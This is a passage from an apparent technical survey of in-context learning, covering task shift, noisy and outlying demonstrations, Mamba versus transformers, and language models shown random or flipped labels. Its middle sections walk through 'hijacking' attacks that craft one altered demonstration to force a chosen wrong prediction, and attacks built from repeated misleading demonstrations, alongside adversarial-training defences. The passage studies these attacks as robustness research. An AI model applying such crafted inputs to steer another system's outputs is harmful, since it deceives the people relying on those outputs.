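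The conclusion survives if the second assumption stands alone. With $T$ demonstrations, noise of variance $\sigma_y^2$, and $S_m$ for the total squared error of $w_m$ on the demonstrations, Lin and Lee's formula then simplifies to

$$\Psi_w=\frac{S_\beta-S_\alpha}{2\left(\sigma_y^2+T\sigma_w^2\right)} .$$

This is positive exactly when group $\alpha$ fits better. If the groups have no spread, it reduces to the weighting in Raventós and colleagues' list estimator. The result holds whatever function produced the demonstrations, so it applies to unfamiliar tasks. But it describes an ideal predictor choosing between groups of linear functions, and does not prove that a transformer chooses this way between, say, linear functions and neural networks.

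Language models seem to select among familiar rules. Wang and colleagues wrote sentences that a reader could sort by sentiment, subject or continent, and replaced the labels with the strings "RqF", "IwZ" and "SdK". As the number of demonstrations grew, the model increasingly followed the criterion they used.

### New labels for an old rule

That experiment also shows why success with meaningless labels is poor evidence that a model has learned a new kind of task. A language model can sort film reviews into "foo" and "bar" without ever having seen those labels used for sentiment. But it only needs to find a demonstration that resembles the query and copy its label. (Swapping "positive" and "negative" raises different problems, which a later section covers.)

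Wang and colleagues trained small transformers to do this kind of retrieval. Within a prompt, each label was the same number of rows below its input in a table of vectors, and that number changed from prompt to prompt. Models trained on a wider range of labels did better on labels they had never seen. The result was similar when the model had to compute a linear function of the input and then find a demonstration with a similar value. Only the model trained on the widest range could use completely new labels.

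The successful tests used new labels, but the underlying function was still linear. When the researchers replaced it with a quadratic function, all three models failed, however many labels they had seen, even though the right label was in the prompt. To copy the right label, a model must first recognize which inputs are alike, and these models had learned a measure of similarity that suited only linear functions.

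### From networks to linear functions

Garg and colleagues report what looks like a clearer exception. They trained a transformer on two-layer networks of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{100}\alpha_i\max(0,\,w_i^\top x),$$

then tested it on linear functions, which it had never seen. The table compares its normalised error with that of an actual two-layer network that they trained on the same demonstrations.

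| Demonstrations | Transformer | Trained network | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0 |

The transformer clearly learned the linear functions. It even did better on them than on networks like those in its training, where its error after 100 demonstrations was 0.17. However, every linear function is also a two-layer network, because

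$$w^\top x=\max(0,\,w^\top x)-\max(0,\,-w^\top x).$$

A network can represent a linear function with two hidden units and $\alpha_i=0$ for the other 98. The linear functions were therefore rare members of the training class, and testing on them was a task shift. The transformer's slow progress supports this reading. A model that recognised the functions as linear would have needed only 20 demonstrations, but the transformer needed about as many as a network does.

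Transfer in the other direction, from linear functions to networks, should be much worse. On average, the best linear function accounts for half the mean squared output of such a network, so a learner restricted to linear functions through the origin cannot get its normalised error below 0.5. Yadlowsky and colleagues' results fit this. Their network-trained model kept improving on linear functions as the prompt grew, though it lagged behind models trained on them.

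### Language models on unfamiliar functions

A new class is harder to define for a language model. Wang and colleagues tried to construct one for Llama-3-8B. They gave each word one of ten labels by multiplying 30 of the 4,096 numbers in its embedding by a random matrix. The model's accuracy stayed near the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The model did much better when the same ten word–label pairs recurred, which let it copy the answer. Llama-2-7B gave the same results.

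Failing this test doesn't show that the models cannot learn new functions, because the test is too hard. The rule has 300 unknown weights, and a learner that doesn't know which 30 of the 4,096 numbers matter would need a great many demonstrations to find it. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model that solved a similar task, but each word had only 20 numbers, and the model could learn during training how the labels were made.

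Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on tasks where the correct output was a familiar answer spelled backwards, such as the antonym of a word with its letters reversed. The model was more likely to reverse the query itself. They take this as a preference for the more common task, but it could also reflect the difficulty of spelling, since the model reads tokens instead of letters.

Models do succeed at some two-step tasks. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5". All the language models in the study picked up the pattern to some extent, and Llama-3 (8B) and Phi-4 (14B) were nearly perfect after eight demonstrations. The test questions were chosen so that copying an earlier answer would not work. Addition and adding one are both very familiar, so the task is probably a new combination of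 known steps. Solving it still takes more than choosing a single known task, and the result resembles the success with new sums of waves.

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on random curves, some smooth and some jagged, drawn from Gaussian processes (probability distributions over functions). The models' errors were generally close to those of the ideal statistical method and well below those of copying the nearest demonstration's output.

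The stated settings make this result less impressive. The curves and the added noise both have a variance of 0.001, so always answering zero gives a mean absolute error of about 0.036, and perfect knowledge of the curve still gives 0.025. Copying the nearest output cannot beat 0.036, because the copied value is also noisy. A model could therefore beat the copying rule by predicting values near the average. Akata and colleagues also found no noticeable difference in error between one-dimensional and four-dimensional inputs, although 50 random points are very sparse in a four-dimensional space.

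### Fine-tuning on the new prompts

If a kind of task is missing from training, the obvious remedy is to train on it. Akata and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3 models on smooth curves by adjusting a small set of added weights, and the models' predictions became more like those of a method that expects smooth curves. Fine-tuning risks forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it had before.

Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, work out when this happens in a single layer of softmax attention. Their theory changes the inputs and keeps the tasks linear. Each training input is one of $K$ vectors $v_1,\dots,v_K$ of length 1, all at right angles to one another. To answer a query $v_k$, the layer only has to find the demonstrations with the same input and copy their output. If every vector appears equally often, the share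 of attention that goes to the right demonstrations is

$$\frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{e^{\alpha_k}+\sum_{n\ne k}e^{\beta_{nk}}},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the attention score between $v_k$ and itself, and $\beta_{nk}$ is its score with another vector $v_n$. Training raises the first and lowers the others.

The layer is then given a new set of vectors $u_1,\dots,u_K$. If these are at right angles to all the old ones, every score is zero and the layer averages the outputs, for a normalised error of $1-1/K$. The layer can also average the outputs when there are no new directions. With two vectors, rotating both by 45° can place a query exactly halfway between $v_1$ and $v_2$, so the layer splits its attention evenly and its normalised error on that query is 0.5.

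Fine-tuning on the new vectors repairs this. To see the effect on the old ones, Deng and colleagues assume that each $u_k$ overlaps only with its counterpart $v_k$, by an amount $\gamma_k$ between −1 and 1. Suppose fine-tuning raises the score of $u_k$ with itself by $A_k$ and lowers its score with $u_n$ by $B_{nk}$. The old scores then change as follows:

$$\alpha_k\to\alpha_k+\gamma_k^2A_k,\qquad \beta_{nk}\to\beta_{nk}-\gamma_k\gamma_nB_{nk}.$$

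Fine-tuning never lowers the score for the right match. It lowers the scores for wrong matches if the two overlaps have the same sign, and raises them if the signs are opposite. With two vectors, $A$ and $B$ are equal, so for the old query $v_2$, the right match's margin over the wrong one changes by $\gamma_2(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)A_2$. If $\gamma_1=1$, fine-tuning improves the old ability when $\gamma_2=0.5$, where the change is $0.75A_2$, and damages it when $\gamma_2=-0.5$, where the change is $-0.25A_2$. If $\gamma_2=0$, the margin does not change.

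In Deng and colleagues' formula, an overlap of zero is a large shift but does no harm, so the formula does not support their advice that larger shifts bring more forgetting as a general rule. Their experiment with BERT, an older language model, matched the formula. When they rotated the model's internal vectors and retrained its last layer, forgetting was lowest near 90° and clearly present near 180°. BERT was classifying pairs of sentences without demonstrations, so this tests the geometry and not in-context learning. Results from a small standard transformer matched the formula less well. Its error on the old inputs rose at overlaps of both 0.75 and −0.75, although the formula predicts harm only at the negative overlap.

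Only one of their experiments changes the function class. They trained small transformers with one to three layers on linear functions, then fine-tuned them on two-layer networks. How much the models forgot depended on the overlap between old and new inputs, much as it did when the functions stayed linear.

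## Noisy, outlying and adversarial demonstrations

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the demonstrations were correct, even when they came from an unfamiliar distribution. When demonstrations are wrong, the harm depends on how the errors arise. Small random errors partly cancel out, but one very large error can dominate a prediction, and an adversary can choose an error that moves the prediction to a particular value.

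### Random noise in the outputs

Garg and colleagues tested the mildest kind of corruption on their 20-dimensional model, which had trained only on noiseless prompts. They added Gaussian noise with variance 1 to outputs that had variance 20. The model's error closely followed that of least squares, except when the number of demonstrations was near 20. Both errors peaked around that number and then fell again, a pattern called double descent.

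The peak has the same cause as the one on unfamiliar functions. Least squares fits all 20 outputs exactly, and here they include noise. The inputs usually have only small components in some direction, and the fit magnifies the noise there. In one dimension, for example, noise of 1 at an input of 0.1 changes the estimated slope by 10.

Ridge regression avoids the peak because it penalises large weights. The table gives the normalised errors, measured against the true function, that statistical theory predicts for the two methods. The ridge figures are approximate. With 19 to 21 demonstrations, the average error of least squares is infinite.

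| Demonstrations | 10 | 15 | 18 | 22 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.053 |
| Ridge regression, best penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.046 |

Training without noise does not lead a model to learn the ridge solution, because the best penalty for its training prompts is zero. With 20 or fewer demonstrations, the model also cannot detect noise by checking the fit, since an exact fit always exists. With more than 20, the noise shows up as scatter, but the model was never trained to respond to it. Akyürek and colleagues' models, which were trained on noisy outputs, did match ridge regression, so the limitation comes from the training data rather than the architecture.

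### Occasional large errors

Least squares is a poor benchmark when a few errors are very large, because it squares each error, so one error of 10 counts as much as a hundred errors of 1. In the regression simulations of *Tuning free Catoni type joint robust estimation* (2025), noise with frequent extreme values made least squares much worse in about the worst 5 per cent of runs. Statisticians have designed robust methods for such data. Huber regression counts large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square, and Tukey's biweight counts all errors above a certain size equally.

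These methods also have limits. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026) describes a regression problem with clustered outliers. The true slope was 2, but estimates averaged 0.92 for least squares, 1.32 for Huber regression and 1.45 for Tukey's biweight.

A network can learn to discount outliers if its training data contain enough of them. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) gives an example from a neighbouring field, where researchers train networks to read a whole data set and output an estimate. Here the networks estimated the mean of a Gaussian from contaminated samples. A network trained with contamination from a very heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with one degree of freedom) learned to suppress outliers of every size tested, much as Tukey's biweight does. Networks trained with milder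 contamination were still sensitive to the most extreme values, probably because their training data contained none.

The tails of the task distribution matter in a similar way. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, regression models trained on heavy-tailed weights did better than those trained on light-tailed weights when the task shift was large, but worse when it was small.

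In classification, the location of label errors can matter more than their number. *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context* (2026) studies a one-head softmax model that must locate a threshold on a line, with one label above it and another below. When labels close to the threshold were random, longer prompts still reduced the model's error to a low floor. When every label on the line had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the model's error stayed large. This may be because the model locates the threshold from extreme cases, such as the lowest input with the upper label, and one wrong label far from the threshold can create a false extreme.

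### Mamba and transformers

Some researchers have asked whether other architectures filter out bad demonstrations better than transformers do. The main alternative is Mamba, a network that reads a sequence one position at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory. At each position, learned gates determine how much new information enters the memory and how much old information stays.

In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) trained Mamba and transformer models on 20-dimensional regression prompts that contained dummy pairs. In one task, 90 per cent of the pairs in a long prompt were the same dummy, with an input of all ones and an output of 1. In the other, half the pairs were dummies that varied. For a given amount of computation, Mamba did better than the transformer with the identical dummies but worse with the varied ones. A hybrid of the two architectures did well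 on both tasks.

These dummies are easier to spot than most real errors. One kind was the same every time, and the varied dummies had 20-number outputs, while a genuine output is one number followed by zeros. The models also saw the same kinds of dummy throughout training. The experiment therefore tests how well a model can ignore recognisable dummies, but not whether it can detect a plausible but wrong output.

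Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, analyse a similar problem in classification. Each input contains a pattern that determines its label. Outliers also contain an extra vector, and their labels may be wrong. A single layer of linear attention finds the demonstrations with the same pattern as the query and adds up their labels. If a share $\alpha$ of these labels is flipped and all the votes count equally, the total is proportional to

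$$(1-\alpha)-\alpha=1-2\alpha,$$

which has the wrong sign once $\alpha$ exceeds one half.

A one-layer Mamba model multiplies each vote by a gate. With $p_i$ for the vector that represents demonstration $i$, $w$ for a learned vector, and $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, the gate is

$$G_i=\sigma(w^\top p_i)\prod_{j>i}\left(1-\sigma(w^\top p_j)\right).$$

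The product runs over all later positions, including the query. Training on prompts with outliers makes $\sigma(w^\top p_i)$ almost zero when the extra vector is present, so the outlier has little effect on the prediction. The theorem guarantees accurate predictions even when most demonstrations are outliers, provided that the training prompts contained enough outliers and the new extra vectors resemble those seen in training. In simulations with 20 demonstrations, Mamba's error stayed below 1 per cent with almost 80 per cent outliers, while the linear-attention model failed once outliers were in the majority.

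The comparison is less informative about ordinary transformers, because they use softmax. The table shows accuracy in another experiment, with three-layer models and outliers at random positions.

| Share of outliers | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 96.5% | 94.1% | 90.7% | 81.0% | 67.8% |
| Softmax attention | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% |

At 50 per cent, Mamba scored 99.7 per cent, hardly better than softmax attention. Mamba was also more sensitive to the order of the demonstrations. When all the outliers came just before the query, its accuracy fell to 82.7 per cent, while softmax attention stayed at 99.3 per cent. Li, Lu and colleagues attribute this to the gates, which give less weight to demonstrations further from the query. But under the formula, an outlier whose gate is fully closed does not reduce the weight of earlier demonstrations,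 so the gates must have remained partly open. Training on prompts with outliers next to the query raised accuracy on such prompts to 95.5 per cent and lowered it slightly on others.

### One chosen demonstration

An adversary who knows the model can do far more damage with a single pair. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, prove this for the single linear-attention layer whose prediction rule appeared earlier. They call the attack hijacking because the adversary aims for a particular wrong output rather than just any error.

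Suppose the adversary replaces one of $M$ demonstrations with $(x_{\text{adv}},y_{\text{adv}})$. The rule then gives

$$\hat y=R+\frac{y_{\text{adv}}}{M}\,x_{\text{query}}^\top\Gamma^{-1}x_{\text{adv}},$$

where $R$ is the contribution of the unaltered demonstrations and $\Gamma$ is the matrix stored in training. The altered pair contributes a separate term with no upper limit. To force the output $y_{\text{bad}}$, the adversary only has to solve for the altered output:

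$$y_{\text{adv}}=\frac{M\,(y_{\text{bad}}-R)}{x_{\text{query}}^\top\Gamma^{-1}x_{\text{adv}}}.$$

The denominator is nonzero with probability one. The adversary can also keep any nonzero output and solve for the input instead. The theorem holds at every stage of training, so early stopping gives no protection.

In a one-dimensional example with $\Gamma=1$, the prompt is "(1, 0.5), (−1, −0.5), (1, 0.5), (−1, −0.5), query 2". The average of $y_ix_i$ is 0.5, so the layer correctly predicts 2 × 0.5 = 1. To force a prediction of 10, the adversary can change the last output from −0.5 to −18.5. The average is then (1.5 + 18.5)/4 = 5, and the prediction is 2 × 5 = 10. Changing the last input from −1 to −37 and keeping its output at −0.5 has the same effect.

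Least squares is also vulnerable to altered outputs. Its prediction is likewise a weighted sum of the outputs, so changing one of them can produce any prediction. In the example, the squared inputs sum to 4, so least squares estimates a slope of 20/4 = 5 and also predicts 10.

An altered input, by contrast, has a limited effect on least squares, which divides by the spread of the inputs in the prompt. With the last input at −37, least squares estimates a slope of 20/1,372 and predicts 0.03. Whatever the value of that input, the estimated slope stays between −0.04 and 0.54. In higher dimensions, an altered input can do more harm, but its effect is still limited as long as the other inputs span the space. Its effect on the linear layer has no limit, because that layer divides by a matrix fixed in training.

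The same formula shows how conspicuous an attack must be. Suppose there are 20 dimensions, training and testing both use 40 demonstrations, and the adversary wants to move the prediction by 4.5, the standard deviation of ordinary outputs. If the input is typical, the adversary must change the output to about 60. An altered input needs to be only about three times its usual length, because the adversary can point it in the same direction as the query.

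### Attacks on full transformers

Anwar and colleagues then attacked GPT-2-type models trained on the same 20-dimensional regression problem, mostly with eight layers and 40 demonstrations. For each prompt, their target was the query's output under a weight vector at right angles to the true one. A gradient-based search then adjusted the inputs, outputs or both in randomly selected demonstrations to bring the prediction close to the target. The results average over 1,000 prompts and three training runs.

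They measured ground-truth error, the squared difference between the prediction and the correct output, and targeted attack error, the squared difference between the prediction and the adversary's target. If the correct output is 2, the target is 8 and the model predicts −5, the ground-truth error is 49 and the targeted attack error is 169. In this case, the attack has made the prediction badly wrong without bringing it close to the target.

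Changing one input was enough to bring the prediction close to the target. Changing only outputs usually required changing them in several demonstrations, whereas one is enough for the linear layer. Changing both inputs and outputs worked slightly better than changing inputs alone.

The failure of attacks that alter a single output is only weak evidence of robustness. When Anwar and colleagues ran a similar search against least squares, altering a single output was again much less successful than altering a single input. The algebra guarantees that some altered output will always reach the target, so that search did not go far enough. A more thorough search might succeed against transformers too, at least for targets within the range of predictions the model can produce. The theorem's guarantee that an attacker can force any prediction cannot carry over to models with final layer normalisation,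 because the normalisation limits how large their predictions can be.

The transformers fail even though the prompt contains enough information to find the right answer. Without noise, the true weight vector fits every unaltered pair exactly. If one of 40 pairs is altered, a random set of 20 has an even chance of excluding it, so fitting random sets until one fit matches 39 pairs would find the right answer after about two tries on average. Compared with this procedure, a transformer whose prediction an attacker can control by altering a single input is seriously lacking in robustness, even though least squares is also vulnerable.

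Deeper models were not consistently more robust. Longer prompts helped when the number of altered demonstrations was fixed, but made little difference when the adversary could alter a fixed share of them. (Anwar and colleagues trained a separate model for each length.) The linear formula gives the same pattern because it divides each pair's contribution by $M$. Doubling the prompt length therefore halves the influence of one altered pair but does not change the influence of a fixed share.

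### Training on altered prompts

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacks against its current version. At each step, Anwar and colleagues ran a short search for altered demonstrations, then trained the model to give the correct output despite the alterations. They did this either for all 500,000 steps of training or only for 100,000 steps after ordinary training. The two schedules gave similar protection, so adversarial training can still protect a model that has already trained normally.

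Training with three altered demonstrations made models much more robust when seven were altered, especially if the training attacks had changed inputs. Training against one type of attack also partly protected models against others. Training on altered inputs helped only modestly against altered outputs, but it greatly improved robustness when inputs and outputs changed together, which is unsurprising because 20 of the 21 altered numbers belong to the input. Accuracy on clean prompts fell moderately for models trained on altered outputs and very little for the others.

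Anwar and colleagues call this success surprising because efficient robust regression is hard in general, but this version is easier than most. With up to ten altered pairs among 40, the true weight vector fits at least 30 pairs, while any other fits at most 29. With seven altered pairs, fitting random sets of 20 would take about 240 tries on average to find it. The experiment doesn't cover the difficult cases, which involve noise or many more dimensions.

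It is also unclear how well the protection would hold against a stronger adversary. The test attacks used 100 search steps and the training attacks five, but both used the same kind of search. Kumano (2026) notes in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that many defences for neural networks that take less computation than adversarial training seemed robust until stronger attacks broke them, though adversarial training itself has been among the most reliable.

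Kumano proves a stronger guarantee for a different problem, in which the demonstrations are clean and the adversary slightly alters the query. Each task has two classes, with the inputs in each class following a Gaussian distribution. The class means are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and both classes have covariance $\Sigma$, up to a random rotation that the model must infer from the demonstrations. The best classifier for clean queries weights the directions by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the adversary can move the query by a limited distance, the best weights are

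$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where the number $\tau$ grows with that distance. A sufficiently deep linear transformer trained on altered queries approaches the lowest possible error under attack on every task in this family, including new ones, as the number of training tasks and demonstrations grows. A model with ordinary training does not, even with unlimited data.

A small example shows why robustness can reduce accuracy on clean queries. Let $\mu=(1,\,0.2)$, with variances of 1 and 0.01 in the two directions. The second direction is more informative because it varies so little, so the best clean classifier gives it 20 times the weight of the first. But an adversary who can move the query by 0.2 can cancel the class difference in that direction. The best robust classifier, with $\tau\approx0.1$, therefore gives the second direction only twice the weight of the first.

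| Classifier | Error on clean queries | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean queries | 1.3% | 33% |
| Best under attack | 8.5% | 17.5% |

More data cannot remove this conflict, because each classifier is already optimal for its purpose. Anwar and colleagues' regression problem has no such conflict when only a few demonstrations are altered, since the clean pairs still determine the answer. Their models therefore lost accuracy because of imperfect learning.

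### What transferred attacks reveal

If two models run the same algorithm, an altered prompt that controls one model's output should also control the other's. Anwar and colleagues used this idea to test claims that transformers learn gradient descent or least squares.

The first experiments used the exact attacks from the theorem. These attacks controlled the output of a trained linear layer almost perfectly, which confirms the formula. In GPT-2-type models of every depth tested, the same attacks caused large errors but did not produce the intended outputs. Those models therefore do not perform the single step of gradient descent that the linear layer does.

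The researchers compared the transformer's predictions on altered prompts with those of least squares. The gap between them grew as the adversary's target moved further from the correct output. With altered inputs, the gap was much larger when the attack had been designed against the transformer than when it had been designed against least squares. This suggests that transformers have weaknesses of their own as well as some they share with least squares. With altered outputs, this difference between attacks appeared only in the 12-layer and 16-layer models.

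Attacks also transferred between transformers that differed only in their random seed. They transferred easily for models with three or six layers but less and less well for larger ones, despite similar accuracy on ordinary prompts. Anwar and colleagues take this as evidence that large transformers trained in the same way may learn different algorithms.

The results show that the models respond differently to unusual prompts. It is less certain that they use different algorithms, as Anwar and colleagues acknowledge, because two networks could carry out the same basic procedure with different internal numbers. Their approximations might then fail on different prompts, and a search for the worst possible prompt would find those failures.

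### True but misleading demonstrations

An adversary can sometimes mislead a model using only correctly labelled demonstrations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, study a classifier whose label depends on which side of a boundary the input lies. The adversary picks a point very close to the query but across the boundary, gives it its correct label, and repeats it $N$ times, so every demonstration has the opposite label to the query. The training tasks cluster around a typical boundary, so a trained model can usually classify the query correctly with no demonstrations.

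The model is a stack of $L$ linear attention layers, which can perform $L$ steps of gradient descent. The starting point is the typical boundary, stored in the weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that all the steps have the same size, and prove that the best size $a$ is about $1/(nL)$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations in a training prompt. This ignores constants and logarithmic factors. With $d$-dimensional inputs, each step on the misleading demonstrations multiplies the gap between the model's output and the wrong label by about $1-aNd$. After all the layers, the remaining share of the gap is

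$$(1-aNd)^L\approx\left(1-\frac{Nd}{nL}\right)^L.$$

A larger share means the model keeps more of its original answer, which is usually correct. The share falls as the adversary adds demonstrations and rises with the length of the training prompts. It also rises with the model's depth, so Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that deeper models are more robust because they take smaller steps.

The conclusion about depth depends on the factors that the approximation ignores. On an ordinary training prompt, each step multiplies the error by about $1-an$. Suppose that the best step size leaves 1 per cent of the initial error at every depth $L$, so that $1-an=0.01^{1/L}$. The total step size then grows with depth instead of staying constant. The table shows the share of the gap that remains when $Nd=n/2$.

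| Layers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size exactly $1/(nL)$ | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Step size that leaves 1% of the training error | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

With the fixed rule, depth helps only slightly and soon stops helping. With the adjusted step size, deeper models are less robust. Longer training prompts help in both cases.

In experiments with trained linear transformers, deeper models were nevertheless more accurate on misleading prompts, though accuracy fell towards 50 per cent at every depth as the adversary added demonstrations. Deeper models may do better because a single large step can overshoot. If $Nd=3n$, the adjusted step in a one-layer model moves the output almost three times as far as the wrong label, while eight smaller steps bring it to the wrong label and no further. If so, depth would help mainly when there are many misleading demonstrations.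 Depth gave no consistent advantage in Anwar and colleagues' GPT-2-type models, which were tested on altered demonstrations instead of true ones.

An ideal learner that knew the labels were noiseless would learn nothing new from a second copy of a true demonstration. In gradient descent on squared error, however, every copy adds to the update, so the adversary can override the stored answer by repeating one fact.

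## Language models shown wrong labels

The linear classifier at the end of the previous section had a typical boundary stored in its weights, and repeated demonstrations could override it. A language model has far more knowledge stored in its weights, and nobody knows exactly what that knowledge includes. This makes language models harder to test, because a correct answer may come from that knowledge instead of the demonstrations.

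### Recognising a task and learning one

Suppose a prompt contains four labeled film reviews, then a fifth without a label: "A warm, funny film → negative; Dull from start to finish → positive; I loved every minute → negative; A waste of an evening → positive; A superb cast →".

A model might learn from the pairs that favourable reviews are labelled "negative" in this prompt and answer "negative", which is called task learning. Or it might use the prompt only to identify the task as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, then rely on what it learned about sentiment in training and answer "positive", which is called task recognition. With correct labels, both would lead to "positive", so accuracy on ordinary prompts cannot distinguish them.

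The answer the user wants depends on why the labels are wrong. If someone mixed up two spreadsheet columns, the user wants the true label, "positive", but if the user deliberately redefined the words, they want "negative". Most researchers score the model against the true label, so a model that learns perfectly from fully flipped labels gets an accuracy near zero.

The table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for three idealised models on a task with two labels.

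| Model | No demonstrations | Correct labels | A quarter wrong | All flipped | "Foo" and "bar" as labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on prior knowledge | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Learns the majority pattern | 50 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Cannot do the task | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

None of the three models loses accuracy when a quarter of the labels are wrong. Only the model that learns the majority pattern is robust in the sense used in earlier sections, because it infers the right answer from partly wrong evidence. The model that relies on prior knowledge is unaffected because it ignores the labels, so it would not help on a task it didn't already know. The third model does no better than chance even with correct labels, so wrong labels don't lower its accuracy.

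### The dispute over random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in the demonstrations with randomly chosen ones and found that this made little difference to performance. They used six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though they ran the two largest models on only six of the datasets. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. They ran every model with both a direct method, which picks the label that is most probable given the input, and a channel method, which puts each label before its input and picks the label that makes the input most probable.

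Nearly all the models lost between 0 and 5 points when the demonstrations had random labels. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Some models kept most of the benefit of demonstrations even when every label was wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97 per cent of that benefit on multiple choice, but lost nearly 10 points on classification.

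Other changes to the demonstrations lowered performance more. Using inputs from unrelated text lowered several models' scores by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered the direct method's scores by 5 to 16 points. When the demonstrations contained only inputs or only labels, the models did about as well as with no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly convey the kind of input, the set of possible labels and the format. They wrote that if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels, their findings suggest that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt.

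But they also noted that three of the models, run with the direct method, were not significantly better than random guessing on many of the classification datasets. Wrong labels could hardly lower accuracy in those cases.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, argued that averaging over datasets had hidden the effect. They tested GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets, varied the share $s$ of correct labels, and fitted a straight line to the accuracy $y$:

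$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1 s.$$

They call the slope $\beta_1$ the sensitivity. With the direct method it averaged about 0.31, so each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points, and going from all correct to all wrong lowered it by about 31 points. On a task with two labels, random labels are right half the time, so the line predicts a loss of about 15 points. This is several times the average loss that Min and colleagues found.

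Sensitivity ranged across datasets from slightly below zero to 0.815 for a hate speech dataset. Where it was below 0.1, the models mostly struggled with the task even when all the labels were correct. Many results that look robust therefore belong in the last row of the table above.

A second measure compares the benefit of correct labels with the benefit of having demonstrations at all:

$$\text{GLER}=\frac{y_{\text{correct}}-y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}}-y_{\text{none}}}.$$

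The ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER) is the share of the accuracy gain from demonstrations that comes from the labels being right. If a model's accuracy is 50 per cent without demonstrations, 65 with random labels and 80 with correct ones, the ratio is 15/30, or one half.

The hate-speech figure may exaggerate how much the models learned. Suppose nine posts in ten are harmless, and the demonstrations have the same proportions. A model that always repeats the most common label in the prompt is right 90 per cent of the time. Flipping all the labels makes "hateful" the most common, and the same model is then right 10 per cent of the time. Its accuracy falls by 80 points although it never learned any relation between posts and labels. Yoo and colleagues checked for this by balancing the labels in the demonstrations for the unbalanced datasets. Sensitivity fell but remained substantial,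 at 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J.

Sensitivity also rose with the number of demonstrations. It fell when the prompt described the task in more detail, and when the researchers used the channel method or corrected the label probabilities for the model's built-in bias toward certain labels.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on which demonstrations are chosen. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) tested prompts whose demonstrations were similar to the query, and found that random labels markedly lowered accuracy on almost every dataset. A likely reason is that models copy the labels of similar examples, which works well only when those labels are correct. Min and colleagues' result is therefore an average over particular tasks and methods, so it would be risky to assume that labels don't matter in a new application.

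### Flipped labels and larger models

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested whether a model would follow a consistent pattern that contradicts what it learned in training. Random labels cannot test this because they contain no pattern. The researchers flipped a growing share of the labels on six tasks with two labels each. Their prompts had 16 demonstrations per label, and they scored 100 queries per task against the true labels.

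The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with correct labels to 22.5 per cent with all labels flipped. Reversing all its usual answers would have given 9.7 per cent, so if it simply reversed some answers and kept the others, it reversed about 84 per cent of them. Small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and often didn't drop below 50 per cent. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50 per cent, so the flipped labels stopped them from favouring their usual answers but didn't make them favour the reversed ones.

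Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with scale. Part of their argument is circular, because they classify all the GPT-3 models as small based on their similar behavior, even though the largest has 175 billion parameters. Google's PaLM models provide a cleaner comparison because they come in three sizes with the same training data. The larger PaLM models also followed flipped labels more.

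This makes larger models less robust by the usual measure. A small model that ignores the labels keeps its accuracy when an annotator has swapped them, and a large model that learns from them loses it. The same ability helps the large model when the labels are right but unfamiliar. When Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters were close to guessing, while the 540-billion-parameter model did far better. (As an earlier section explained, success with meaningless labels may only require copying the label of a similar demonstration.)

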